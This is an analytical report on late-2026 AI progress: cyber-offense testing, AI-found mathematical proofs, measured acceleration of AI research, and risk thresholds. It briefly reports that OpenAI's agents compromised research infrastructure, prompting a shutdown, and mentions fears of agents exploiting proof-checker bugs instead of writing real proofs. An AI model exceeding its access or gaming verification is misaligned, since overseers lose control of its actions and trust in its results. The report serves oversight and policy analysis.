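Finding a flaw now takes mostly computation, but repairing it involves many people. Somebody has to confirm the report, judge how serious the flaw is, write a patch and check that it doesn't break anything. Every organisation that uses the software then has to install the patch, often after testing it on its own systems. Better AI can shorten much of this work, but a hospital may still have to wait until it can safely switch off a machine to update it. Publishing a patch can also draw attackers to the flaw before everyone has installed the patch.

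Money is another limit. Whittaker notes that PHP's maintainers receive more and more flaw reports, while the number of contributors stays about the same and large technology companies do not pay their share.

In *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025), Benjamin Murphy and Twm Stone examine the organisations most at risk, which they call "trailing-edge organizations". These depend on old software, have too few security staff and install patches slowly. Such an organisation may have been safe because attacking it was not worth an expert's time, but it becomes worth attacking if AI makes each attack much cheaper. Murphy and Stone add that attackers will also develop exploits sooner, so matching the speed of today's best defenders won't be enough.

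The shortage of skilled attackers has also protected people. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026), from the American research institute RAND, compares AI agents from April 2026 with the chatbots of 2025. In RAND's earlier study, access to AI gave people no statistically significant benefit on hacking tasks, and they almost never solved the harder ones. The newer agents make such attacks available to many more people, including those without special expertise.

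AI could also change what the most skilled attackers can do. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, observes that states must plan major cyber operations long in advance and that capable AI could remove this limit. *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack* (Sulmeyer, 2026) argues that cyberattacks have rarely had broad and lasting effects because attackers lacked experts, could not predict the results and faced complicated secrecy rules. Sulmeyer expects AI to help mainly with the shortage of experts. A state could then attack many targets at once, but it might still not know how much damage it would do or how its opponent would respond. The evidence for superhuman AI is much weaker on such questions of strategy.

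### What test ranges leave out

AISI's ranges are easier to attack than many real networks because they have no human defenders and lack security tools that organisations often use. AISI also did not penalise the model for actions that would have set off alarms. In a real company, an alarm at the fifth step might lead staff to disconnect the computer, preventing the other 27 steps. AISI therefore concludes only that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended networks once it has access to them.

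OpenAI tested Astra on well-protected software, which fills part of this gap. But defeating a browser's protections is different from staying hidden for weeks in a network that people are watching. AISI plans to add active monitoring and real-time responses to its ranges, partly because models are becoming too capable for undefended ranges to reveal differences between them.

The ranges also don't directly compare AI with the best human attackers, since the 20 hours for The Last Ones is an estimate. Human experts and AI agents would have to attack the same defended network, with the same time and budget, before anyone could say whether AI is superhuman at carrying out a whole intrusion.

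## Results of AI research in mathematics and the sciences

Mathematics makes it easier to compare AI with the best human experts, because an open problem is one that no person has solved. In autumn 2026, AI systems solved or helped to solve several problems that experts had failed to solve for decades.

### The Riemann hypothesis

Bernhard Riemann posed this problem in 1859. It concerns the zeta function, which starts from the sum

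ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + …

and which mathematicians extend to every complex number s except 1. The function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The hypothesis is that all its other zeros have a real part of exactly 1/2. If so, the prime numbers are spread out very evenly. There are about 37.6 billion primes below a trillion, for example, and the hypothesis implies that a standard formula for this number is off by at most about 1.1 million, or 0.003%.

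On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with Claude. It consisted of 17 million lines of code in Lean, with no ordinary paper. Lean is a language for writing mathematics so precisely that a small program, the kernel, can check every step. According to the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026), Lean, introduced in 2013, spares mathematicians much of the repeated checking that proofs normally need.

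Code that passes Lean's check can still mislead, for instance by proving a slightly different statement from the one claimed. To catch such problems, Xena's blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), published eight days earlier, had set out tests for AI-written proofs. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified within a day that Alpöge's proof passed all of these tests. Experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis. Dozens of people compiled the code, two tools confirmed that it proved exactly that statement, and several independently written checkers accepted the proof.

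Using several checkers guards against bugs in any one of them. Breitner, who wrote one such checker, recalls in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that AI models became very good at finding these bugs in 2026, and that some people feared an agent would exploit one instead of writing a real proof. Breitner had not seen an agent do this unless asked to. Breitner's checker comes with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false proof, assuming standard set theory.

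It is harder to say how much of the work was Claude's. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude*, argues that current AI could not have done it alone, because Alpöge guided the work for months. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* also concludes that the proof seems to have needed Alpöge's expertise, but quotes him as writing that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". In August, Anthropic had reported that Claude could not resolve the hypothesis when asked to, although the attempt produced a related new result. The proof is therefore evidence of what an excellent mathematician and an AI can do together, but nobody has shown that either could have done it alone.

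Other results needed much less guidance. In July, Alpöge used Claude Fable 5 to disprove the Jacobian conjecture, a decades-old claim about polynomials, and the model worked on it during the football World Cup final. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* reports that several independent mathematicians have verified the disproof. In October, OpenAI released hundreds of papers at once. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites a report that most of the results came from a single prompt. According to Xena, only about 45% of the 722 papers came with Lean code. OpenAI has retracted three of the papers without Lean code because of a sign error.

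### Quantum Yang–Mills theory

On 26 October 2026 OpenAI announced an AI proof that "pure" quantum Yang–Mills theory is mathematically well defined in four dimensions, three of space and one of time. Physicists use quantum Yang–Mills theory to describe gluons, the carriers of the strong nuclear force. The pure version includes gluons but leaves out matter such as quarks. *Yang-Mills Exists* (2026), by 4 gravitons, traces the theory to a type of theory that Yang and Mills wrote down in 1954. Physicists had calculated with it for decades, but nobody had proved that it was well defined in four dimensions.

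This is half of a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each. The other half, still open in late November, is to prove that the theory's lightest particle has a mass above zero (the "mass gap").

A committee of five outside experts examined OpenAI's proof. Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026), in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, explain that a computer can determine whether a formal proof is valid, but people had to decide whether the theorem was the one OpenAI had announced. The theorem was at first slightly too weak to establish that the theory in the proof was Yang–Mills theory. The committee wrote stronger tests, and the submission passed them. The committee also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work that the proof relies on.

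Outsiders cannot easily tell how much OpenAI's staff contributed, because the company named no human authors. The confirmed result is narrower than OpenAI's full submission. According to KITP's *Statement by the Yang-Mills Working Group*, the submission also covers quantum chromodynamics (the full theory of the strong force) and completions of the Standard Model of particle physics. The committee has released the remaining material, marked as unassessed.

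### Two assumptions in computer science

The 3SUM problem is to determine whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero, and the usual method takes about n² steps for a list of n numbers. The all-pairs shortest paths problem is to find the shortest route between every pair of points in a network, and the usual method takes about n³ steps for n points. Computer scientists had long assumed that no method could lower either exponent, and they used these assumptions to argue that many other problems were hard too.

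Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams refuted both assumptions in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (October 2026). The exponent in the running time falls from 2 to 1.9992 for 3SUM and from 3 to 2.9995 for APSP. For a million numbers, the 3SUM improvement saves only about 1% of the steps (1,000,000^0.0008 ≈ 1.011), and the new method's overhead could easily outweigh that saving. The theoretical effect is much larger, because arguments that relied on these assumptions no longer show that the other problems are hard.

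Vassilevska Williams states in a note on the write-up that an internal Anthropic model produced the proof. The two authors then simplified and strengthened it. Specialists could build on the AI's breakthrough within their own field, which is closer to ordinary scientific collaboration than an output of 17 million lines of code.

### Why proofs suit AI

A proof checker can determine definitively whether a proof is valid, without an experiment. An AI can therefore try thousands of arguments and keep only those that pass. It can also split a long proof into short ones and check each separately, so an early mistake need not invalidate everything after it. Luck is much less of a problem than it was in AIDE²'s grading, because a false proof remains invalid however many times an AI submits it.

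Mathematicians can take far longer to judge whether a proof is correct when it has no formal check. On the day Alpöge released the code, the mathematician Ravi Vakil announced a 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis. Alessandro Masullo had written the draft without AI. Torres reports that readers using AI models found problems in it within hours. Masullo considers it far from ready, and mathematicians are still working through it.

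Checking is also fast. Michael Rubinstein, a number theorist at the University of Waterloo, reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that he finished four separate checks of the original code a day after its release. Experiments on patients, materials or ecosystems cannot give such a certain answer so quickly.

### Research that waits for the physical world

Codreanu and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. On average, the scientists said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week. If they could use all the saved time equally well, they would do about 1.2 times as much work in a 40-hour week. But 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that when AI makes some stages of research easier, the bottleneck moves to later stages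 such as testing and checking.

These figures are scientists' own estimates, and METR's 2025 trial of programmers showed that people can badly misjudge how much time AI saves them. Google and Google DeepMind, which have an interest in the results, helped run the study behind these figures. The growing backlog is more convincing than the hours saved, because it is less flattering to AI and fits how laboratories work, where an AI can suggest a hundred new compounds in an afternoon but somebody still has to make and test them.

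Drug development shows how long the later stages can take. On 9 September 2026, Insilico Medicine gave the first patient in a Phase 3 trial rentosertib, a drug for lung scarring that it had found with AI. Phase 3 trials test whether a drug works and is safe enough in a large group of patients. *Insilico Medicine Doses First Patient in GENESIS-IPF-3* (2026) calls this trial the first Phase 3 trial of a drug found with generative AI. The lead investigator expects approval in three to four years if all goes well.

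Faster AI would do little to shorten that wait, since patients have to take the drug long enough for doctors to see what it does. AI could save time in other ways, by choosing drugs less likely to fail or designing better trials. Until the trial has results, rentosertib only shows that AI can help find a candidate good enough for late testing.

### Solving and understanding

In September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, objected to AI companies' pursuit of famous problems. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao and colleagues, 2026), they accept that AI can now solve major problems. But they argue that a solution is only a proxy for understanding, which is what mathematicians really want, and that companies harm mathematics by treating its problems as a benchmark. De Toffoli and Duede go further in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty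 triumph*, arguing that a proof must be intelligible and give people insight.

The Riemann proof illustrates their concern. Experts told Quanta Magazine that they could not understand Alpöge's outline of the argument. Rubinstein has begun a guide in the style of ordinary number theory, with help from three AI systems. The guide is 265 pages long so far and reduces the hypothesis to thirteen other statements, none of which it fully proves.

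People may come to understand an AI proof only after it is released. Five days after Alpöge's release, Luke Sernau, colleagues at Anthropic and Claude posted a version of about 76,000 lines, less than 0.5% of the original length. Human experts have also worked through an earlier AI proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis. One mathematician called its implications "staggering" in Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026).

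The medallists' objection is strong as a point about the purpose of mathematics, but it gives little reason to doubt AI's ability to solve problems. A theorem is true even if nobody understands the proof. Likewise, if an AI found a training method that halved the cost of a model, its developer would save the money even if nobody could explain the method.

Understanding a result matters more when people want to use it in a new setting. Anthropic's automated safety researchers, for instance, found a method that worked very well on one problem and much less well on others, and a good theory might have predicted the difference. Understanding also matters for oversight. People can trust the Riemann proof without following it because they agree on exactly what it had to prove. Nobody has defined safety for an AI system as exactly, so a developer that cannot understand a new system has no comparable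 check.

### A limit in the search for elliptic curves

AI does not always find a new idea, even where answers are easy to check. An elliptic curve has an equation such as y² = x³ + ax + b. Its rank is the number of independent solutions in fractions needed to generate all the others, apart from a finite set. A computer can easily confirm that a list of solutions is independent, so anyone who finds a curve of high rank can prove that its rank is high.

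Quanta Magazine reports in *Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits* (2026) that AI-assisted searches raised the record rank of an elliptic curve from at least 29 to at least 32 between August and November. People had taken 18 years to raise it from 28 to 29. However, the new searches used an existing technique, which the mathematician Noam Elkies pioneered in 2006, and mathematicians still don't know whether ranks have an upper limit.

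A few months without a new method is weak evidence of a lasting limit, since Claude had also failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis in August. But it shows that a reliable check is not enough without a person or system to think of a promising place to look.

### What the proofs imply for AI research

Eliezer Yudkowsky sees the Riemann proof as a warning about self-improvement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes his argument that the same methods should make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", including making better AI. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, considers this possible but suggests that the necessary intelligence may not extend far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and programming.

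Yudkowsky's argument is strongest for the parts of AI research that resemble mathematics, such as designing algorithms and speeding up code. After the recent proofs, it is hard to argue that AI lacks the depth or originality for such work. Torres cites a number theorist who thinks the Riemann argument uses most of the number theory of the past 50 years, and few human researchers could combine so much.

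Testing a new training method requires experiments, unlike proving a theorem, so success in mathematics cannot show whether a shortage of compute would hold back automated AI research.

The proofs are also weak evidence of research judgement. People had known for decades that the Riemann hypothesis and Yang–Mills theory were worth working on, whereas an AI researcher has to choose among ideas whose value is unknown. Companies announce their successes without saying how many attempts failed. A mathematician loses little from a failed proof once a checker has rejected it, but a laboratory that builds a large training run around the wrong idea can lose months and much of its compute.

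## Measurements inside AI companies

The best evidence of how much AI speeds up AI development comes from inside the companies, whereas tests show what AI can do on assigned tasks. Company records measure three quantities that are easy to confuse. Activity is how much people and agents do, such as how much code they write. Researcher output is how much useful research a person gets done. Progress is how fast the company's models improve. METR (2026) notes that measures of progress always lag, because nobody can observe a gain in capability until a model has it.

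Anthropic's figures for the three are about eight, four and two.

| Quantity | Increase | When | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activity: code merged per engineer per day | 8 times | April to June 2026 | 2024 |
| Researcher output: median estimate by 130 staff | 4 times | March 2026 | Working without AI |
| Progress: METR's estimate of the pace of improvement | About 2 times | October 2026 | March 2024 to October 2025 |

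The dates and the points of comparison don't match, but the figures would differ even if they did.

### Why the three figures differ

Anthropic says the eightfold rise in lines of code almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Staff now have Claude do jobs they would once have skipped, such as building exploratory tools and clearing up old problems, and this work adds more to the line count than to the research.

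Code is also only one part of research. Suppose output equals the square root of the amount of code times the square root of everything else, such as planning and interpreting results. Eight times as much code, with no gain elsewhere, then gives about 2.8 (√8) times the output. METR researcher Kwa (2026) tried several standard economic models and found that coding agents more than doubled researchers' output in all of them. That result assumes the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and Kwa says others at METR disagree with the conclusion.

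The fourfold figure comes from a poll in which Anthropic asked staff on its research teams how much they produced with Mythos Preview, compared with what they would have produced without AI on the same kinds of projects. Anthropic expects the true gain to be somewhat lower, partly because METR's earlier research found that developers overestimate how much AI helps them. The results also depend on how the question is worded. In a survey published in May by METR (2026), the median participant reported working three times as fast with AI, but put the increase in the value of the work at only 1.4 to 2 times. One reason for such a gap is that people usually try their best ideas first, so the extra ideas they now have time for are worth less.

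Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains how large a literal fourfold gain would be. Anthropic would have to be as well off now as it would be if every technical employee had no AI but could do four hours of work, including thinking, writing and meetings, in each hour without tiring. The post described a gain this large as very unlikely in April 2026.

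Even if the gain were real, models would not improve four times as fast, because researchers need compute to test their ideas. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

software progress ∝ (labour)^0.55 × (R&D compute)^0.45

With the same compute, four times the labour makes software progress about 2.1 times as fast (4^0.55). Models also improve because companies train them with more compute, and faster researchers don't speed that up. If software and training compute normally contribute equally to progress, the overall pace is multiplied by the average of 2.1 and 1, or about 1.6. A real fourfold gain in March would therefore be compatible with a doubled pace in October, when the staff had better models.

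### Anthropic's own figures

In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, up from a few per cent before February 2025. Anthropic's leaders have put the share at 90% or more when they include scripts and experimental code. Engineers still decide what the code should do and review what Claude writes.

Claude's success rate on the most open-ended coding tasks reached 76% in May, up 50 percentage points in six months. In one such task, a routine upgrade had started crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude little more than some text and access to the computers, and in about two hours it found the obscure setting responsible and confirmed a fix. Anthropic estimates that this would normally take two to three days. The 76% is less reliable than a score on a fixed test, because another copy of Claude judged which sessions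 had succeeded and the mix of tasks changed over time. But these problems probably can't fully explain a gain as large as 50 points.

Anthropic's engineers now produce code faster than people can review it, so an automated Claude reviewer also checks every proposed change. When Anthropic ran this reviewer on old changes, it caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on the company's website. That helps human reviewers, but the automated check still missed about two-thirds of those bugs.

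The evidence on research judgement is weaker than the evidence on code. Claude's 64% success rate at proposing a better next step came from 129 cases where the researcher had gone wrong. Anthropic also tested 127 cases where the researcher had chosen well, and the models' proposals won only about 20% of the time. At those rates, Claude would beat the researchers more than half the time only if over two-thirds of their decisions were poor. These results suggest that Claude could be a valuable second opinion when a project is going badly, but give little reason to let it take over.

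In September, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed regular public reporting. The measures cover the share of AI R&D that AI performs, how well people oversee the agents, and how a company divides its compute. At Anthropic, the share of work that AI did with only high-level supervision rose from 1% in March to 26% in August.

This measure is more informative than the share of code Claude writes, because it depends on how much direction people give. An engineer who dictates every function and one who only sets a goal can both have code written entirely by Claude, but only the second has handed over most of the work. Still, agents probably take over the easiest work first, so the first quarter of the work may be much easier to automate than the last.

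### OpenAI's figures

OpenAI reported in September that its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. Before June, the agents' total running time had been less than the human total.

The 3.1 figure means that agents, including those started by other agents, ran for a combined 24.8 hours for every eight-hour human workday, as eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* explains. It measures activity, so a night spent on a dead end counts as much as a night spent on a discovery. Usage is also very uneven. In mid-August the median researcher used just over $600 worth of computation a day at OpenAI's public prices, while the heaviest tenth each used more than $7,000. The average of 3.1 therefore probably overstates how much a typical researcher delegates.

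OpenAI also found that the number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August. Agents may have made experiments easier to set up, but OpenAI's compute grew a lot over the period, so researchers could have run more experiments anyway.

Agents still need help with longer tasks. Over the preceding six months, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. The overall success rate for these tasks was therefore more than twice the rate of success without intervention. Little of what agents write is high-level planning.

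Some of OpenAI's more convincing evidence comes from its internal help desks. Several teams held office hours for researchers whose experiments had gone wrong. Attendance fell in 2026, and one team stopped holding them. Requests in a main support channel also fell, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel that took over those requests. Unlike a poll, this evidence doesn't depend on people judging their own productivity, though it doesn't measure how much faster research became.

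OpenAI shut down the service it used for training on 20 July, after its agents had compromised research infrastructure, and brought it back with tighter controls. On 7 August it also restricted work on Astra. In the following week, according to OpenAI's data, the compute allocated to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, while the allocation to other models rose by 17.2%.

The other models started with a larger allocation, so their increase offset about 85% of Astra's loss. By these figures, total compute for this work fell by only about 2%. The restriction limited work on the riskiest model but hardly reduced the company's training and experiments as a whole. This matters for any plan to slow AI down by restricting one kind of model at a time.

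### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The companies chose which of these figures to publish and how to calculate them. In 2026, Anthropic let staff from METR, an outside organisation, work at the company from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The METR staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staffing and AI use.

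The data included benchmark scores for models that Anthropic had not released. To place these models on the same timeline as the public ones, METR dated each by the day most employees gained access to it. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models. Anthropic could also refuse individual requests for data. METR therefore reached its own conclusions, but based them on numbers that Anthropic supplied.

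METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for analysing the data. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, note that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public while its chief executive was calling for slower progress. Anthropic could have had reasons to make its progress look fast to investors and slow to regulators, so it's hard to say which way its interests would have biased the data.

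### How much faster the models improve

METR's main benchmark evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. AECI scores have risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before.

The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, but it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other reasonable choices in METR's analysis, such as a different assumption about how the difficulty of the test tasks varies, give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Most of these alternatives fit the data about equally well, so the benchmarks alone can't rule out a very small acceleration.

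Unreleased models strengthen the case that progress has sped up. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) points out that adding the newer internal models to the graph raised an earlier estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. He also notes that the newer models rule out an explanation that the public models alone leave open, which is that Mythos Preview was a single large jump and the pace was otherwise unchanged.

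The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR suggests this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. Earlier scores that were too low would make the company's rise since then look steeper than it was. Anthropic also had a relatively slow period before late 2025, which makes any later speed-up look larger.

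Most of the METR team concluded, from the benchmarks and other evidence, that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The team said it would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3. The estimate covers only well-specified tasks, whose results are easy to grade, and progress on open-ended work could be slower.

Despite this uncertainty, the finding surprised informed observers. Mowshowitz reports that Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026.

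### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

A faster pace would be evidence of a feedback loop only if AI caused it. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speedup. It subjectively estimates that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, though other factors probably played a large role when the pace first picked up in late 2025. If the pace has doubled, an 80% share means that without AI it would be about 1.2 times the old pace.

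Anthropic's employees disagreed on the cause. One told METR that researchers used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and now try far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. In informal polls on the company's chat system, which METR treated as very loose evidence, staff estimated on average that in October the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work.

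Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that a figure near 12 is nevertheless about what a doubled pace requires. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and has not seen the redacted evidence. She notes that software is only one source of progress. If software and training compute used to contribute equally, and compute keeps its old pace, then software must improve three times as fast to double the total, because (3 + 1) ÷ 2 = 2. She uses a range of two to three to allow for uncertainty about the size and cause of the speed-up.

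Cotra then assumes that labour and experimental compute matter equally to software progress, so doubling the pace with labour alone takes 4 times as much labour, and tripling it takes 9 times as much. Faster progress also uses up easy ideas sooner, which raises her estimate to about 10 times as much labour. She stresses that the true figure could be much higher or lower. Her estimate agrees with the staff polls, which shows that a 12-fold gain in personal speed and a twofold gain in progress can both be right, but neither number is certain enough to confirm the other.

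Tadepalli thinks METR overestimates AI's contribution. If AI makes researchers more productive, a company has a strong reason to buy more compute for their experiments, because a shortage of it would otherwise hold them up. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but experiments use compute too. In Greenblatt's formula, if labour and R&D compute both triple, software progress triples, and compute contributes 45% of the gain on a logarithmic scale. Reducing AI's 80% share by 45% leaves 44%, which fits Tadepalli's conclusion that AI's share is below half.

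This argument is based more on incentives than on a measurement of what Anthropic did. The dispute is also partly about how to divide the credit between compute and AI, because the extra compute would have been less useful without AI. The answer still matters in practice, because if the speed-up needed a lot of experimental compute, governments could limit the speed-up by restricting that compute.

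*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread of short posts by a pseudonymous blogger, raises a more basic objection. OpenAI's rate of progress on the Epoch Capabilities Index roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced "reasoning" models, which it trained with large-scale reinforcement learning to think at length before answering. Nobody credited coding agents, because they were not yet good enough. Anthropic's rate doubled only in late 2025, perhaps because it adopted the same training method later. If so, neither doubling would be a sign that AI was speeding up its own development.

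This fits METR's view that other factors mattered in late 2025, and public data can't easily refute it. A new training method should bring a faster but fairly steady pace, as it did at OpenAI, whereas help from ever better AI should make the pace keep rising. One year of data is too little to distinguish the two explanations reliably. METR may have had better evidence when it settled on 80%, but Anthropic redacted METR's reasons.

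Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, adds that the acceleration matters even if AI supplied little extra research effort. In that case, each unit of effort must have produced more progress than expected, which would also make a future feedback loop stronger. Davidson also thinks the doubled pace rules out the strongest claims that a shortage of compute would cancel the benefits of extra labour, though compute could still become a bottleneck later. If Tadepalli is right that Anthropic greatly increased its experimental compute, the doubled pace is weaker evidence about bottlenecks, because it no longer shows what researchers can do without more compute.

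*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Outsiders can't examine the analysis behind this conclusion because Anthropic redacted it.

### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the report, but METR could disclose any removals and say whether the findings depended on the removed information. METR could share its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster.

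This reason is plausible because a detailed explanation of what sped up Anthropic's research would help its rivals. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check. He also said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that AI was speeding up research, though it was hard to determine by how much. According to Brinsa, METR did not endorse the company's reasoning and noted that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

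The public evidence supports an acceleration of uncertain size, and most of METR's team reached a more confident view after seeing private evidence. Because METR is independent, that view deserves more weight than a company's own statement. But the team is small, and it found that much of the private evidence had several plausible interpretations.

### When a company should take warning

Companies set thresholds in advance to avoid deciding under competitive pressure how much automation is too much. A threshold can describe a system's abilities, the pace of research, or a model's score on some measure. Anthropic's experience in 2026 shows why choosing among these is difficult.

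In its February risk report, Anthropic considered whether Claude Opus 4.6 could automate R&D in any field, relying partly on a survey of employees who used the model. In an external review, METR (2026) found the evidence inadequate. The survey had too few participants and its answer options were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". Anthropic also overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before it could automate all of it. METR still agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low, but for other reasons, including its own tests of the model.

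Tests of ability have since become less useful as a warning, because a test that every new model passes can't measure how far a model's ability exceeds it. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post on the company's next report, says that Anthropic still rated the risk from automated R&D as low, but with less confidence, because models had reached the top of its best task-based tests.

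The latest version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect in July 2026, includes a threshold for the pace of research called "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Cotra explains that the threshold is met when Anthropic observes or expects overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to AI research, and when AI's automation of research, as opposed to more compute or other inputs, is a plausible cause.

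This definition captures acceleration long before full RSI, but it's hard to apply. Progress is visible only afterwards, and the second condition requires judging what caused it, which Anthropic's own staff disagree about. The result also depends heavily on the baseline. METR compared the current pace with the period from March 2024 to October 2025, which included a slow stretch for Anthropic. The current pace could be less than double the company's fastest sustained pace.

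According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), Anthropic said in its August report that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. METR also read the private version, in which, according to Brinsa, the company's central estimate was a speedup factor just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also wrote that the overall speedup plausibly exceeded a factor of two. From figures in the private report, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

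In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought those models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold. In early November, Anthropic told prospective investors in its share-sale documents that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra interprets METR's report to mean that Anthropic has already met that threshold.

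Cotra's conclusion follows if METR's central estimates are right, because a doubled pace caused mainly by AI would meet both conditions. But the estimates range from 1.3 to 3, with the threshold of 2 in the middle, so they are too uncertain to settle the question. "Plausibly crossed" is about as much as the public evidence supports. That may be enough for an early warning, since a company that waits for certainty about a lagging measure will get its warning late.

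OpenAI treated evidence more cautiously in August, when it restricted Astra because the model *might* have critical cyber capabilities. Its announced milestones for research capabilities, such as the automated research intern it reached in September, are goals rather than safety limits. OpenAI also argues that the law should require it and other companies to report their progress towards RSI publicly.

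### Pacing progress by perplexity

In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a measure that companies could use to limit themselves. Perplexity shows how well a model predicts text after its initial training. Suppose a model gives the words that actually come next probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The geometric mean is 1/4, so the perplexity is 4, and the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely words. Researchers often use the logarithm of this number, called the pretraining loss:

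loss = ln(perplexity) = −average of ln(p)

Here p is the probability the model gave to each actual word or piece of a word. In the example, the loss is ln 4, or about 1.39. Better models have a lower loss.

Under Pachocki's proposal, companies would adopt "common limits" that combine loss with other measurements. Each company would promise not to exceed a limit until it had reached a particular milestone in its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour. Pachocki published OpenAI's loss figures going back to GPT-3.5, while accepting that they would show competitors more clearly where the company stood.

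Limiting loss has a clear advantage over limiting compute. If researchers learned to get the same result with half the compute, a compute limit would let them train a much stronger model, but a loss limit would still stop them. A METR employee quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) makes this point because efficiency gains seem to be a large part of the recent acceleration. The employee was less sure that perplexity is exactly the right measure.

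Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December by publishing the company's own loss curve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after its initial training. But loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later training that teaches models to write code and solve scientific problems. The table gives examples from oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of the reply.

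| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but o3 scores 22 points higher. GPT-4.5 has a clearly lower loss than o3 but scores 12 points lower. Three versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet (3.5, 3.6 and 3.7) also have nearly the same loss but score 130, 133 and 140. A limit on loss alone would have treated GPT-4o and o3 as about equally advanced.

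Kaplan also warns that a company could change its loss figure by adjusting the mix of training data or the format of the test. Each company measures loss with its own code, so outsiders can compare how fast the curves fall but not the values themselves. A limit on loss would also push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which might be more dangerous. OpenAI's data make this concern credible. When it restricted Astra, most of the compute went to other models within a week, and companies would probably redirect compute just as quickly if they couldn't use it to lower loss.

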